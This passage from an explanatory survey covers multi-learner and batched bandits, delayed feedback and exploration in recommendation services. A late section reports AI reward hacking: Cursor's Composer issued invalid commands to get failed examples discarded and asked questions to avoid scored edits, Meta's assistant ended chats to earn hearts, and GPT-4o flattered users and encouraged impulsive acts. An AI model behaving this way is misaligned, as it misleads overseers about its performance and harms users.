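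Their greedy method can do better when the learners' goals are diverse enough. If the diversity and the gaps between actions stay the same as learners are added, the main part of the total regret does not grow. A separate term of K × H, or about one episode's reward per learner, does grow.

### Keeping only the latest data

These results assume that the group keeps everything it observes. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration*, asked what happens if it keeps only the last episode. Their learners estimate the values of actions directly, without a model of the MDP. Each one adds its own random noise to the pooled rewards, much as in seed sampling, but draws new noise for every episode. To save data, the program treats similar pairs of states and actions as one "aggregated state", and Γ is the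 number of these. If L is the number of episodes, the two versions compare as follows:

| Data kept | Storage grows with | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | L × H × K | H^(5/2) × Γ × √(L × K) |
| Last episode only | H × K | H^(5/2) × Γ × L × √K |

Over 100 episodes, the second version needs a hundredth of the storage, but its bound is ten times higher. In both versions, regret per learner falls with the square root of the number of learners. But in the second, total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the learners improve from one episode to the next. The paper defends this version on the grounds that one episode from a large group already provides a lot of information. This is reasonable for a service with millions of users, but less so for a clinic with forty patients.

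If the program uses aggregation and treats two actions as equivalent when their values differ by up to ε, each learner may lose about ε at every step, and adding learners does not reduce this loss.

Chen, Bai and colleagues simulated groups of 1 to 50 learners in random MDPs with 5 to 30 states. For each group size, they generated 500 MDPs and recorded the highest regret. Regret per learner fell roughly with the square root of the group size, as the theory predicts. They ran only the version that discards old data, so the simulations do not show how much discarding data worsens performance in practice.

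### Decisions made before any result

Until the first result arrives, a service has to choose actions for its users without knowing how its exploratory actions turned out. Suppose a service has 10,000 users a day, gives 10 percent of them an exploratory action and learns each outcome seven days later. By the time the first result arrives, 7,000 people have received the exploratory action. If 500 results are enough to show that the action is bad, the first half-day of trials would have been enough, and the other 6,500 people received it only because of the delay. With 100,000 users a day, 70,000 people would receive it before the first result, though 500 results would still be enough.

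Delay also causes losses when the new action is good. During the same week, 63,000 people get the familiar action. If the new one would have produced 0.1 more taps per person, the service misses out on 6,300 taps. Exploring with a smaller share of users reduces the loss from a bad new action but increases the loss from delaying a good one. If the new action could injure somebody, the two losses are not comparable, and the service needs separate safety limits.

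Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, analysed the case in which K decisions happen at once, all their results arrive together, and the next round begins. They compared the group with a single learner that makes the same number of decisions one at a time. Total regret is nearly the same, apart from a "burn-in" term proportional to K, which is the price of choosing blind. In the simplest case, total regret is of the order of

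K + √(K × T)

where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 users a day for 100 days, the burn-in is 10,000 and the rest is 1,000. The two become equal only after 10,000 days, or 27 years. Theorists often dismiss the burn-in because it does not grow with time, but for a large service it can make up most of the loss. Chan and colleagues make the same point about protein design, where one batch may contain a million sequences and take months to measure. They also found that deliberately varying the choices within a batch often improved results in practice.

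### How few updates are enough

If a service can choose when to update, it needs surprisingly few updates. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, studied a bandit whose learner must divide N decisions into B batches and sees results only at the end of each batch. Their method works as follows:

1. In each batch, try all the remaining options equally often.
2. At the end of the batch, drop every option whose average is clearly below the leader's.
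3. In the last batch, use only the option with the best average.

The worst-case regret grows with N to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−B)). For a million decisions, this gives:

| Batches | Order of worst-case regret | Decisions made by the end of each batch except the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 |
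| 1,000,000 (one per decision) | 1,000 | after every decision |

Learning in five batches works almost as well as learning in a million. In general, the number of batches needed is about log log N, which grows so slowly that it is practically constant. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) showed that this many are enough for two options. Gao and colleagues later extended the result to any number of options and proved that fewer batches are not enough. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for contextual bandits in which the learner does not know in advance how often the best actions are nearly tied.

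More updates are worthwhile if the gaps between options are fixed and the aim is much lower regret, growing only with log N. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that using B batches in this case can multiply the best possible regret by up to about N^(1/B). For a million decisions, this factor is 100 with three batches, 10 with six and less than 3 with fourteen. Updating more often than about log N times improves regret by at most a constant factor.

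The sizes of the batches matter more than their number. In the table, regret is of the same order as the size of the first batch, since a learner with no data may choose badly for that whole batch. A service that makes 10,000 decisions a day and updates once a week has about fourteen batches in its first million decisions, but the first contains 70,000. If it splits that batch equally between two options whose rewards differ by 1 point, it loses 35,000 points before its first update, far more than the 2,700 for three well-chosen batches. To get the benefit of well-chosen batches, the service would have to try uncertain options on a small group first and enlarge the group as evidence improves.

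A service loses little by fixing its batch sizes in advance rather than choosing each one based on earlier results. Gao and colleagues proved that adapting the sizes can lower the worst-case regret by at most a factor of B², and *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) finds essentially the same for problems in which similar actions have similar rewards.

Infrequent updates can even help in MDPs that run without a break. In the method of Chen, Dong and colleagues, learners replan only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has at least doubled, so the number of plans grows only logarithmically with N. If the learners replanned at every step, they might keep switching between states that look almost equally good and never settle.

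### What a delay adds

Results from a batch arrive together, but in many services each result has its own delay. A click may come within seconds and a cancelled subscription after months. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) adapts the UCB rule by calculating each option's score from the results that have already arrived. The regret bound is the usual one plus a term for the delay.

The early bounds for this extra term multiplied the average delay by the number of options, and later work removed that factor for ordinary bandits. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, did the equivalent for linear bandits, in which each option has d features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The previous best bound multiplied the delay by d^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 features. Their bound, with logarithms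 left out, is

√(d × N) + the longest average delay of any option

The delay here is measured in decisions, so a week's delay at 10,000 decisions a day counts as 70,000. The square root of a year's decisions is only about 1,900, or 19,000 with 100 features, so the delay term is larger in both cases. The delay term doesn't grow with time, but it grows in proportion to the number of users, while the square-root term grows only with the square root of that number.

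A learner also doesn't have to wait for the slowest results. Suppose half the results arrive within two days and the rest take up to a month. Schlisselberg and colleagues' method can make about twice as many trials as it needs and continue once half the results are in. This multiplies the first term by about 1.4 but cuts the wait from a month to two days.

The shortcut is safe only if the delay is unrelated to the result. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of online sales, where confirming a large purchase may take much longer than registering a click, so the early results are distorted. In an ordinary bandit, this adds no more than the longest average delay. In a linear bandit with d features, the delay term grows by a factor of √d, or ten for 100 features, and Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. Linear bandits use results from one option to judge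 the others, so a distortion in one estimate affects the rest. Health programmes have a similar problem if, for example, a relapse is detected sooner than a lasting recovery.

All these bounds assume that average rewards are fixed. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) explains that if rewards can change arbitrarily, the loss from delay keeps growing with the length of the run. A service whose users' tastes change quickly therefore cannot assume that delay causes only a one-time loss.

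### How much the learners need to communicate

Sharing results takes bandwidth as well as time. In the simplest scheme, each of K learners sends the result of each of its T decisions to all the others, so the number of messages grows with K² × T. With A options to choose from, the method in *Distributed Bandit Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2019) achieves nearly the same regret with about K × log(K × A) messages, however long the run lasts. For 1,000 learners with 10 options and 10,000 decisions each, this is about 9,000 messages instead of 10 billion.

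The learners each begin alone by discarding the options that are clearly bad. The program then divides the remaining options at random among the learners, so that they don't all test the same ones. Each learner reports only the best average it has found. A central server sends the highest of these to all the learners, which drop every option that falls too far below it. Once there are fewer options than learners, the server assigns several learners to each option and combines their results.

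Wang and colleagues also show that if the expected number of messages is below a certain fraction of K, the total regret is of the same order as if the learners worked alone. In the example above, total regret would be about 316,000 points instead of 10,000.

These savings depend on messages arriving instantly and on the set of options staying fixed. If the options change over time, as a shop's stock does, the best method in the paper needs on the order of K^1.5 × d³ messages. With 1,000 learners (K) and 20 features (d), that is about 250 million messages, compared with 200 billion if every result were sent to everyone.

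### When learners come and go

The theorems so far assume that the same learners stay throughout, but users sign up and leave, and patients enter and finish treatment. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* allows for these changes and for people's different preferences. The goal is to find the single option with the highest total reward across everyone present, so the approach is better suited to population-wide decisions than to personalised services.

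When someone joins, the program starts with an estimate of how much they will gain from each option, and that estimate may be wrong by up to P. Each arrival adds up to 2P to the method's regret bound. In the hardest cases, no method can get the expected regret below P/2 per arrival, because somebody who stays for only one round affects which option is best before the program has learned anything about them. If 1,000 people join each day and the estimates for them are off by 0.1, arrivals alone add between 50 and 200 points of regret a day. Unlike burn-in, this continues as long as people keep joining, unless the initial estimates improve.

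The best option can also change even if nobody's tastes do. Suppose 60 users each gain 0.1 more from feed A than from feed B, and 50 each gain 0.1 more from B. Feed A is better for the group, but B becomes better if 20 more people who prefer it sign up. If one option eventually stays ahead by a clear margin and the uncertainty about the population becomes small enough, the program settles on that option and regret stops growing.

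The paper also gives a condition for when it helps to have some learners test the leading option's challengers. Adding explorers reduces the part of the bound that comes from uncertainty about a large population, but each exploratory choice adds some loss. Parallel exploration lowers the bound only if every explorer supplies more than a certain minimum of information. Adding explorers lowers that minimum, but may mean including people whose results reveal less. A service cannot easily work out the right number of explorers in advance, because the condition depends on how informative they are over the whole run.

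## How do recommendation services explore across millions of users?

A recommendation service learns only from users' responses to what it shows them. If it always recommends the videos with the best predicted results, the next version of its model trains only on responses to those videos. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this a closed feedback loop in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. The service and its users reinforce each other's past choices, so users see an increasingly narrow range of videos while much of the catalogue stays undiscovered.

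A greedy recommendation service, which always shows the videos it predicts users will like most, cannot learn that it has underrated a video it never shows. Having more users doesn't help, because the same wrong prediction applies to all of them.

Exploration breaks the loop, but its downsides and benefits fall on different people. The first few hundred viewers of an untested video get, on average, a slightly worse recommendation than usual. If the video turns out to be good, the benefit goes mostly to later viewers and to its creator. An experiment that only compares engagement between viewers who get exploratory recommendations and viewers who don't will therefore measure the loss to early viewers but miss most of the benefit.

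### Counting the videos that succeed

Su and colleagues, who work at Google, measured the benefit on one of the largest short-video platforms. An ordinary A/B test splits the users into two groups but leaves them a common catalogue. If the exploring group discovers a good video, the service soon recommends it to the other group too, and the difference disappears. The experimenters therefore split the videos as well:

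1. Assign, for example, 5 percent of users to the treatment group and another 5 percent to the control group.
2. Assign 5 percent of the videos to each group, preferably keeping each creator's videos together.
3. Show each group only its own videos.
4. In the treatment group, reserve some positions for new and little-watched videos. In the control group, fill every position by the usual ranking.

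The share of users who explore has to match the share of the video catalogue they explore. If 5 percent of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get about a twentieth of the trials it would get in a full launch, and few would become popular.

A video leaves the reserved positions once it has collected a set number of positive interactions. From then on it competes on ordinary terms, and only what happens next counts as success. Without this rule, the treatment group could win simply by giving away views. The number of successful videos changed as follows:

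| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Treatment compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The three-month figures are the most informative because the gain stayed at about 50 percent even for the biggest hits. If exploration mainly promoted mediocre videos, the gain would have shrunk as the threshold rose. The seven-day gap also widened over time because creators in the treatment group went on to make more successful videos than those in the control group, an effect that a simulation with a fixed catalogue would miss. But viewers have limited time, so some of the new successes presumably displaced older videos. The counts alone don't show that viewers were better off.

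### What a smaller catalogue does to viewers

Su and colleagues ran a four-week test of how the size of the catalogue affects satisfaction. For each viewer in the treatment group, the service hid a random share of all videos. The hidden videos stayed the same for each viewer but differed between viewers, so no video disappeared for everyone. The service also nominated extra candidates so that the ranking model had as many to choose from as before.

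The number of satisfied daily users fell significantly, as estimated by the service's model for predicting survey answers. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in successful videos. Su and colleagues conclude that enlarging the catalogue through exploration should make users more satisfied in the long run.

That conclusion infers the benefit of adding videos from the harm of removing them. Hiding videos at random takes away established favourites, whereas exploration adds new videos, which may matter less to a viewer who already has plenty to watch. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off once the pool of videos reaches a certain size.

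Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has since run a test that separates the effect of the content's age from that of its quantity. It withheld everything created after a certain date from one group of users and removed an equal amount of content at random from the other group's catalogue (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *PinEqualizer*). In 2025 the group with new content had 18.5 percent more successful shopping sessions. In North America this was about five times the gain in other sessions, which makes sense because shops change their stock.

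The test measures the combined value of new content and the system that finds it. Growth in that value is a better guide to the system's own contribution, because Pinterest kept improving its exploration. Between 2024 and 2025, the gain in successful sessions from new content grew by 24 percent in North America and 49 percent elsewhere, although better content may explain part of this growth.

### Adding uncertainty to a ranking model

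Reserved positions are a blunt tool. Su and colleagues therefore also tested a neural linear bandit, which explores a video more when the model has seen little that resembles it. The platform's ranking model is a neural network that predicts, among other things, whether a viewer will finish a video. Its last layer turns each pair of viewer and video into a list of 128 numbers, φ, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The bandit leaves the network as it is and treats only the weights in this sum as uncertain. It draws each score from a bell curve with

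mean = the network's usual score

variance = σ² × φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

where Σ = εI + the sum of φφᵀ over past recommendations

The matrix Σ, which Su and colleagues call the covariance matrix, records how much data the service has on each combination of features. The small term εI keeps the calculation stable, and σ² sets the overall amount of exploration.

Suppose there are only two features, comedy and chess, and the logs contain 10,000 comedy recommendations and 4 chess ones. A comedy video has a score of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance that the viewer finishes it. A chess video has a score of −0.4, or 40 percent. With σ² at 10, the standard deviation is √(10/10,000), or 0.03, for comedy and √(10/4), or 1.6, for chess. The score drawn for the chess video will often correspond to a chance between 12 and 76 percent, and it will beat the comedy video's score about 31 percent of the time. Once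 the service has 100 chess results with the same average, this falls to less than 1 percent.

In live use, the method works in four steps:

1. As each batch of user logs arrives, the training program adds its φφᵀ terms to Σ and adjusts the network.
2. At the end of the training run, it inverts Σ once. Doing this after every result would take too much computing.
3. It sends the network and the inverse to the servers.
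4. When somebody opens the app, the servers draw one score for each of several hundred candidates and rank the candidates by these draws.

Su and colleagues set σ² so that the variance roughly matched the disagreement among five versions of the model, a measure of uncertainty that takes more computation to obtain. Both methods gave higher uncertainty for new and unpopular videos, and neither estimate depended much on how active the viewer was.

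In a six-week test, the treatment and control groups each received 0.3 percent of traffic. Positive interactions with new videos rose by between 1.2 and 2.6 percent, depending on the videos' age, and viewers responded well to 1.25 percent more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, so exploration apparently did not worsen these viewers' experience. The improvement probably came from fresher and more varied recommendations rather than from anything learned through exploration, because a group this small adds almost nothing to the models' training data.

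Other tests measured the effects of what the system learns by exploring. With 5 percent of users and videos in each group, the bandit increased the number of successful videos by 5.33 percent at the 100-interaction threshold and 5.66 percent at 1,000. These gains are far smaller than those from reserved positions, probably because the bandit changes the ranking only slightly. Su and colleagues also trained one model on the logs of an exploring group and another on the logs of a control group, then ran both without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploring group's logs, and its lead kept growing for three months.

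### How well the bandit coordinates its learners

If each viewer has a learner, the neural linear bandit makes each learner's draws independently, so two similar viewers will often get different untested videos. It also explores more than textbook Thompson sampling, which would draw one set of weights for the whole model. The scores of identical chess videos would then rise or fall together, and the chance that at least one beat the comedy video would be 31 percent however many there were. The neural linear bandit makes a separate draw for each video, which raises that chance to 97 percent with ten chess videos. An engineer who adds uncertain candidates to the list therefore also increases exploration, perhaps unintentionally.

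The bandit is only partly adaptive because it learns in batches. New results affect the recommendations only after the next training run, and companies typically release such models daily or a few times a day. Between releases, all the servers use the same posterior.

A recommendation service that makes new draws for every request, as Thompson resampling does, cannot commit to a course of exploration. This is harmless if the service only needs to learn whether a viewer will finish a given video. But somebody may need to watch several chess videos before enjoying them, and nothing ensures that the service will keep recommending them for long enough. Reserved positions provide a different kind of commitment by keeping a video on trial until it has gathered enough responses.

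### Getting results back within the hour

*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to make YouTube's recommendations more adaptive. Neural networks trained offline place users and videos in a common space. A program divides the users into 15,000 to 30,000 clusters and links each cluster to its nearest videos. Each link stores running totals of rewards and trials, and a UCB rule chooses a video using the totals for the viewer's closest clusters. A new result changes only a few links, so the system can handle millions of updates per second.

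The median time from showing a video to using the result was 45 minutes. To measure the effect of this delay, Yi and colleagues lengthened it. An extra 20 minutes reduced the total reward from explored videos by 11.8 percent, and an extra 40 minutes reduced it by 22.8 percent. The system took longer to identify weak videos, so it kept showing them.

UCB can cause crowding even within 45 minutes. An untested video starts with an infinite upper bound, so everyone in a cluster who arrives before the first results could receive the same one. To add diversity, the system picks at random from the five videos with the highest scores.

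YouTube used the system in two ways. In the first, it explored about a million new videos with at most 2 percent of traffic, and showed the remaining viewers only the new videos that had done well. In the larger of two versions, satisfied engagement fell by 0.19 percent in the exploring traffic and rose by 0.15 percent in the rest. The gain reached 49 times as many viewers as the loss. YouTube also frequently reshuffled which viewers were in the exploring traffic, which spread the loss among more people.

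In the second use, YouTube aimed to give more videos a chance. It split about ten million fresh videos into ten slices and used 6 percent of user traffic to explore one slice in each experiment. More videos reached each of several thresholds for daily impressions, while engagement fell by 0.05 percent. Yi and colleagues attribute the small loss to the ratio of viewers to videos. Each slice had slightly fewer videos than the first experiment but three times as much traffic, so the system found the good ones sooner. However, impressions measure how often the service showed a video, including during exploration, so they are weaker evidence of quality than Su and colleagues' count of videos that succeed after exploration ends.

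### Spending fewer trials on each item

More recent systems try to get the same information from fewer trials, for example by choosing the audience better. Showing a chess lesson to a bored comedy fan lowers the lesson's average, even though it may be a good lesson. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), a filter on a large short-video service removes a new video from a viewer's list if the predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average so far. For a video that satisfied 60 of its first 100 viewers, the cutoff would be about 50 percent. The filter reduced exploratory showings by 20 percent, while the number of videos that the service could recommend grew by 10 percent. The experiment used the same kind of split between users and items as Su and colleagues' experiment.

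Another way is to start with more realistic expectations of new items. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, studied thumbnails on the gaming platform Roblox, where results take three to seven hours to reach the learner. Thompson sampling often starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the best existing thumbnail is known to succeed 5 percent of the time, the first success rate drawn for a new thumbnail will be higher 95 percent of the time. A poor new thumbnail could then receive nearly all the traffic for hours.

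They fix this by choosing the prior so that a new thumbnail wins a fixed share of the draws at the start. In a 20-day live test, shares of 3 and 10 percent each increased the rate at which users went on to play a game by about 0.2 percent. The proportion of showings that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1 percent to 52.1 percent with the 3 percent share and 50.6 percent with the 10 percent share. The improvement cannot be attributed to the new prior alone, because the old system also erased the results for every existing thumbnail whenever a new one arrived.

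New thumbnails won about 72 percent of the time whether the share was 3 or 10 percent, so 3 percent was enough to find good ones. Roblox still launched the 10 percent version, partly because game developers could barely see a 3 percent share on their dashboards and felt their work wasn't getting a fair trial.

Pinterest got most of its improvement by correcting predictions that were biased against new content. Its ranking models relied heavily on past engagement, which new items lack. Engineers hid some of this engagement data at random during training so that the models would rely more on the content itself. On one of Pinterest's main surfaces, improved features in the ranking model raised engagement with little-explored items by 18.5 percent, and a separate pool for such items raised it by 16.9 percent. A simple UCB bonus added 3.1 percent, and replacing it with a neural linear UCB rule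 added another 5.3 percent. Gudmundsson and colleagues obtained these totals by adding up results from separate launches, so the comparison is rough.

The simple bonus is α/√(1 + β × impressions). If β were 0.01, the bonus would halve after 300 impressions and fall to a tenth of its initial value after 9,900. The service updates the count in real time when it shows an item, before anyone knows whether users liked it. This reduces the crowding that occurs when a UCB rule has to wait for results.

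In the neural linear version, uncertainty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples used to calculate Σ. Doubling that sample for an unrelated reason would have cut exploration across the whole service by about 30 percent, so Pinterest now rescales the bonus to cancel this effect.

Pinterest decided against splitting items as well as users into groups. Dividing the content for every surface and type of item would take too many resources, and each group would see only a fraction of the catalogue, which would worsen the service and distort measures of user satisfaction. Instead, Pinterest runs ordinary A/B tests and counts positive engagement with little-explored items. Discoveries can still leak from one group to the other, but Gudmundsson and colleagues found the effect minimal, especially when few users take part.

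### Assistants that learn from their users

Some AI products now learn from live reactions too, with the model's own output taking the place of the recommended item. Cursor, a programming tool, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

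0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent.

Cursor's model chooses its output partly at random, and training makes well-received outputs more likely. Training requires data from the current version, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw far fewer unwanted ones.

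In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for its coding agent, Composer, with new versions released as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that users kept 2.3 percent more of its edits and sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor also says the later Composer 2.5 gets several updates a day.

Live training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. The training program originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

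Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because people who are trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for code, since a bad edit soon causes trouble, but it is less so for conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a model to predict which of its assistant's replies would get a heart from the user, then used the predictions as part of the reward. Two versions gave this signal different weights:

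| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training encouraged the assistant to end conversations, sometimes by saying goodbye repeatedly. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. With the higher weight on hearts, 100,000 replies would earn 28 more hearts and contain about 2,000 more goodbyes. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship advice and casual companionship, where a pleasing answer may differ most from a useful one. Meta measured the change in hearts by giving different users different versions at the same time. It measured the loss of helpfulness offline, by scoring replies with a model trained on expert annotators' preferences.

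### When one update reaches every user

A video service can try a thousand videos on a thousand small audiences and stop showing the bad ones, but a new version of an assistant is a single action that affects everybody. More users make the measurements more precise but add no diversity. The model's random choices still let Cursor compare one suggestion with another, but they don't provide a second version of the model to compare it with.

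In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so many of them may have received such replies in those few days.

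The usual protection is to release a version in stages. GitHub trains dozens of candidate versions a month for its own edit-suggestion tool, tests them offline and then on GitHub and Microsoft staff, and tries only the most promising on a small percentage of live requests. This is slower than Cursor's approach. Cursor's Tab handles about 33 million requests in a two-hour cycle, so a trial on 1 percent would reach 330,000. But training on live reactions needs large batches because the signal is noisy, so a company that exposes fewer users also learns more slowly. With Composer, Cursor compromises by running automated tests before each release.

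Once everyone has the new version, a company can compare it only with past results, and users' behavior also changes over time. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model's scores can improve because people learn to ask only what it handles well. A short test can also miss an improvement, because users who gave up on a task the old model did badly may never discover that the new one can do it.

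A small trial limits how many people a bad update can reach, but it detects only the problems that somebody measures. OpenAI ran an A/B test before the launch, and the users in it seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user signals. It has since committed to letting such concerns block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

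## Who pays for exploration when everyone can use the results?

YouTube chose which 2 percent of its traffic would bear the downside of exploring new videos. This is harder when the learners, or the people they serve, can decide for themselves. A learner that explores bears the full loss from a bad trial, while everyone who sees the data benefits. Each would rather leave the exploring to the others, which economists call free riding.

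### Ten health authorities and a new drug

In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the two-option bandit to several players who can see one another's results. Information then becomes a public good, and each player is tempted to leave the exploring to others. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing "encouragement effect". If a player's results may prompt others to explore, it has a reason to explore early, because it will learn from their trials too.

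Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, made the problem simple enough to calculate. One of their examples is a group of health authorities that can use an established drug or a new one. The established drug gives a steady reward of s. The new drug is either good for everyone, with occasional successes that average g, or useless for everyone. The first success proves that it is good. As long as none arrives, the probability p that it is good keeps falling. If N authorities want the best result for the whole group, they should all give up on the new drug when p falls to

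p\* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where μ is the rate at which they discount the future, divided by the rate at which a good drug produces successes.

Suppose the disease is rare. The established drug is worth 1 point a year, and a good new drug would bring one success a year on average, worth 2 points. The authorities discount the future by 10 percent a year, so μ is 0.1, and p starts at 50 percent. An authority acting alone should give up when p reaches 8.3 percent, after 2.4 years without a success. Ten authorities acting as one should continue until p is 1.0 percent, which takes 4.6 years of trials in total, or less than six months each.

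Ten authorities that each care only about their own patients do much worse. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, they stop at 8.3 percent, as a single authority would, so together they carry out no more trials than one would alone. The chance of abandoning a good drug is 9 percent instead of 1 percent. There is no encouragement effect, because only a success would persuade others to explore, and after a success there is nothing more to learn.

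Keller and colleagues show that the group learns faster when its members share the work more evenly by taking turns. They also show that taking turns with ever smaller trials can produce nearly the ideal amount of information, though still too slowly. Hörner, Klein and Rady prove in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games* that fully efficient equilibria exist if players can respond to more than the current value of p. Their proof requires rewards that fluctuate continuously, which the drug example lacks.

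Hiding players' results from one another can also help. According to *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, players who see all of one another's results stop exploring at the single-player threshold, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. If they see only one another's actions and exchange simple messages, the best outcome for the group can be an equilibrium, provided they start optimistic and successes are not too frequent.

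These models describe players with separate interests. The learners in a company's recommendation service have no separate interests, and they explore if the company programs them to. Free riding still occurs in such a service when the company compares two algorithms.

### How an A/B test can pick the worse algorithm

A learner can free-ride on another's exploration without being designed to. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) proves that a learner running alongside one that uses a UCB rule can keep its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) studied how this affects A/B tests of recommendation algorithms, which usually train on pooled data. In their model, two users arrive at each step, and a coin toss decides which user gets which algorithm.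 Each algorithm picks an option using all the results so far, and both new results go into the pool. The company then prefers the algorithm with the lower regret.

In their simulations, option A succeeds 80 percent of the time and option B 20 percent. A greedy algorithm starts by trying each option once. In 4 percent of runs (0.2 × 0.2), A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0, and B's average can never fall back to 0. A greedy algorithm working alone will therefore show B to every later user and lose an average of 0.6 points each time. With a million users, the loss averaged across all runs is 24,000 points per run. But if the greedy algorithm shares data with a UCB algorithm, the UCB algorithm soon tries A again. A's average recovers, and the greedy algorithm switches to it.

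Li and colleagues prove the following pattern for any fixed set of options with one clear best:

| Algorithm | Regret when it serves everyone | Regret in a test with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Grows in proportion to the number of users | Stays below a constant |
| Well-tuned UCB | Grows with the logarithm of the number of users | Grows with the logarithm of the number of users |

The company needs to know the middle column, where the greedy algorithm is far worse. The test measures the last column, where it wins.

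The greedy algorithm needs very little data from its partner. It is enough for the partner to have almost certainly chosen the best option more than (4/Δ²) × ln T times by step T, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up. With a gap of 0.6, that is about 150 times in a million steps. The partner doesn't need to supply data on the bad options, because a greedy algorithm that overrates an option keeps showing it, and the new data correct the estimate.

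The test still picks the right winner if the worse algorithm explores too much. Li and colleagues studied versions of UCB and epsilon-greedy with an adjustable amount of exploration. At one setting, regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so it is on the order of 1,000 for a million decisions, compared with 14 for the well-tuned version. Such an algorithm keeps exploring no matter how much data the other algorithm supplies, so it also loses the test. In the simulations, Thompson sampling with a bad prior also lost to Thompson sampling with a better one, but sharing data narrowed the gap by correcting the bad prior sooner.

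A company usually doesn't know in advance whether an algorithm explores too much or too little. Li and colleagues therefore suggest a check that fits into how companies already launch new algorithms, by raising their share of traffic in steps. At each step, the company records the average reward across all users, whichever algorithm they got. If the apparent winner is better, this average should rise as its share grows. If the average falls, the apparent winner may have been relying on exploration that the other algorithm no longer has enough users to provide.

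The harm from a greedy algorithm can stay hidden until almost all users have it. When Li and colleagues compared a greedy algorithm with UCB in simulations with 200 users per run, the greedy one looked better at every share of traffic, and total regret rose sharply only when its share reached about 96 percent. A company that stopped at an even split would have seen no sign of a problem. In a large service the rise would probably come even later, since a few hundred exploring users can provide enough data for a million others. This also suggests a solution, which is to keep a small share of users on the exploring algorithm permanently, much as YouTube did with its 2 percent.

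The check is also weaker in practice because each step in the model starts without data, while a real service keeps what it learned in earlier steps. A greedy algorithm serving all the traffic could therefore keep doing well until new items arrived.

The model also assumes that all users have the same tastes. The more an algorithm relies on each user's own history, the less it gains from other people's data and the smaller the distortion. Li and colleagues suspect that no test design can pick the right winner for every pair of algorithms, but they have not proved it.

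### Evidence from a live test

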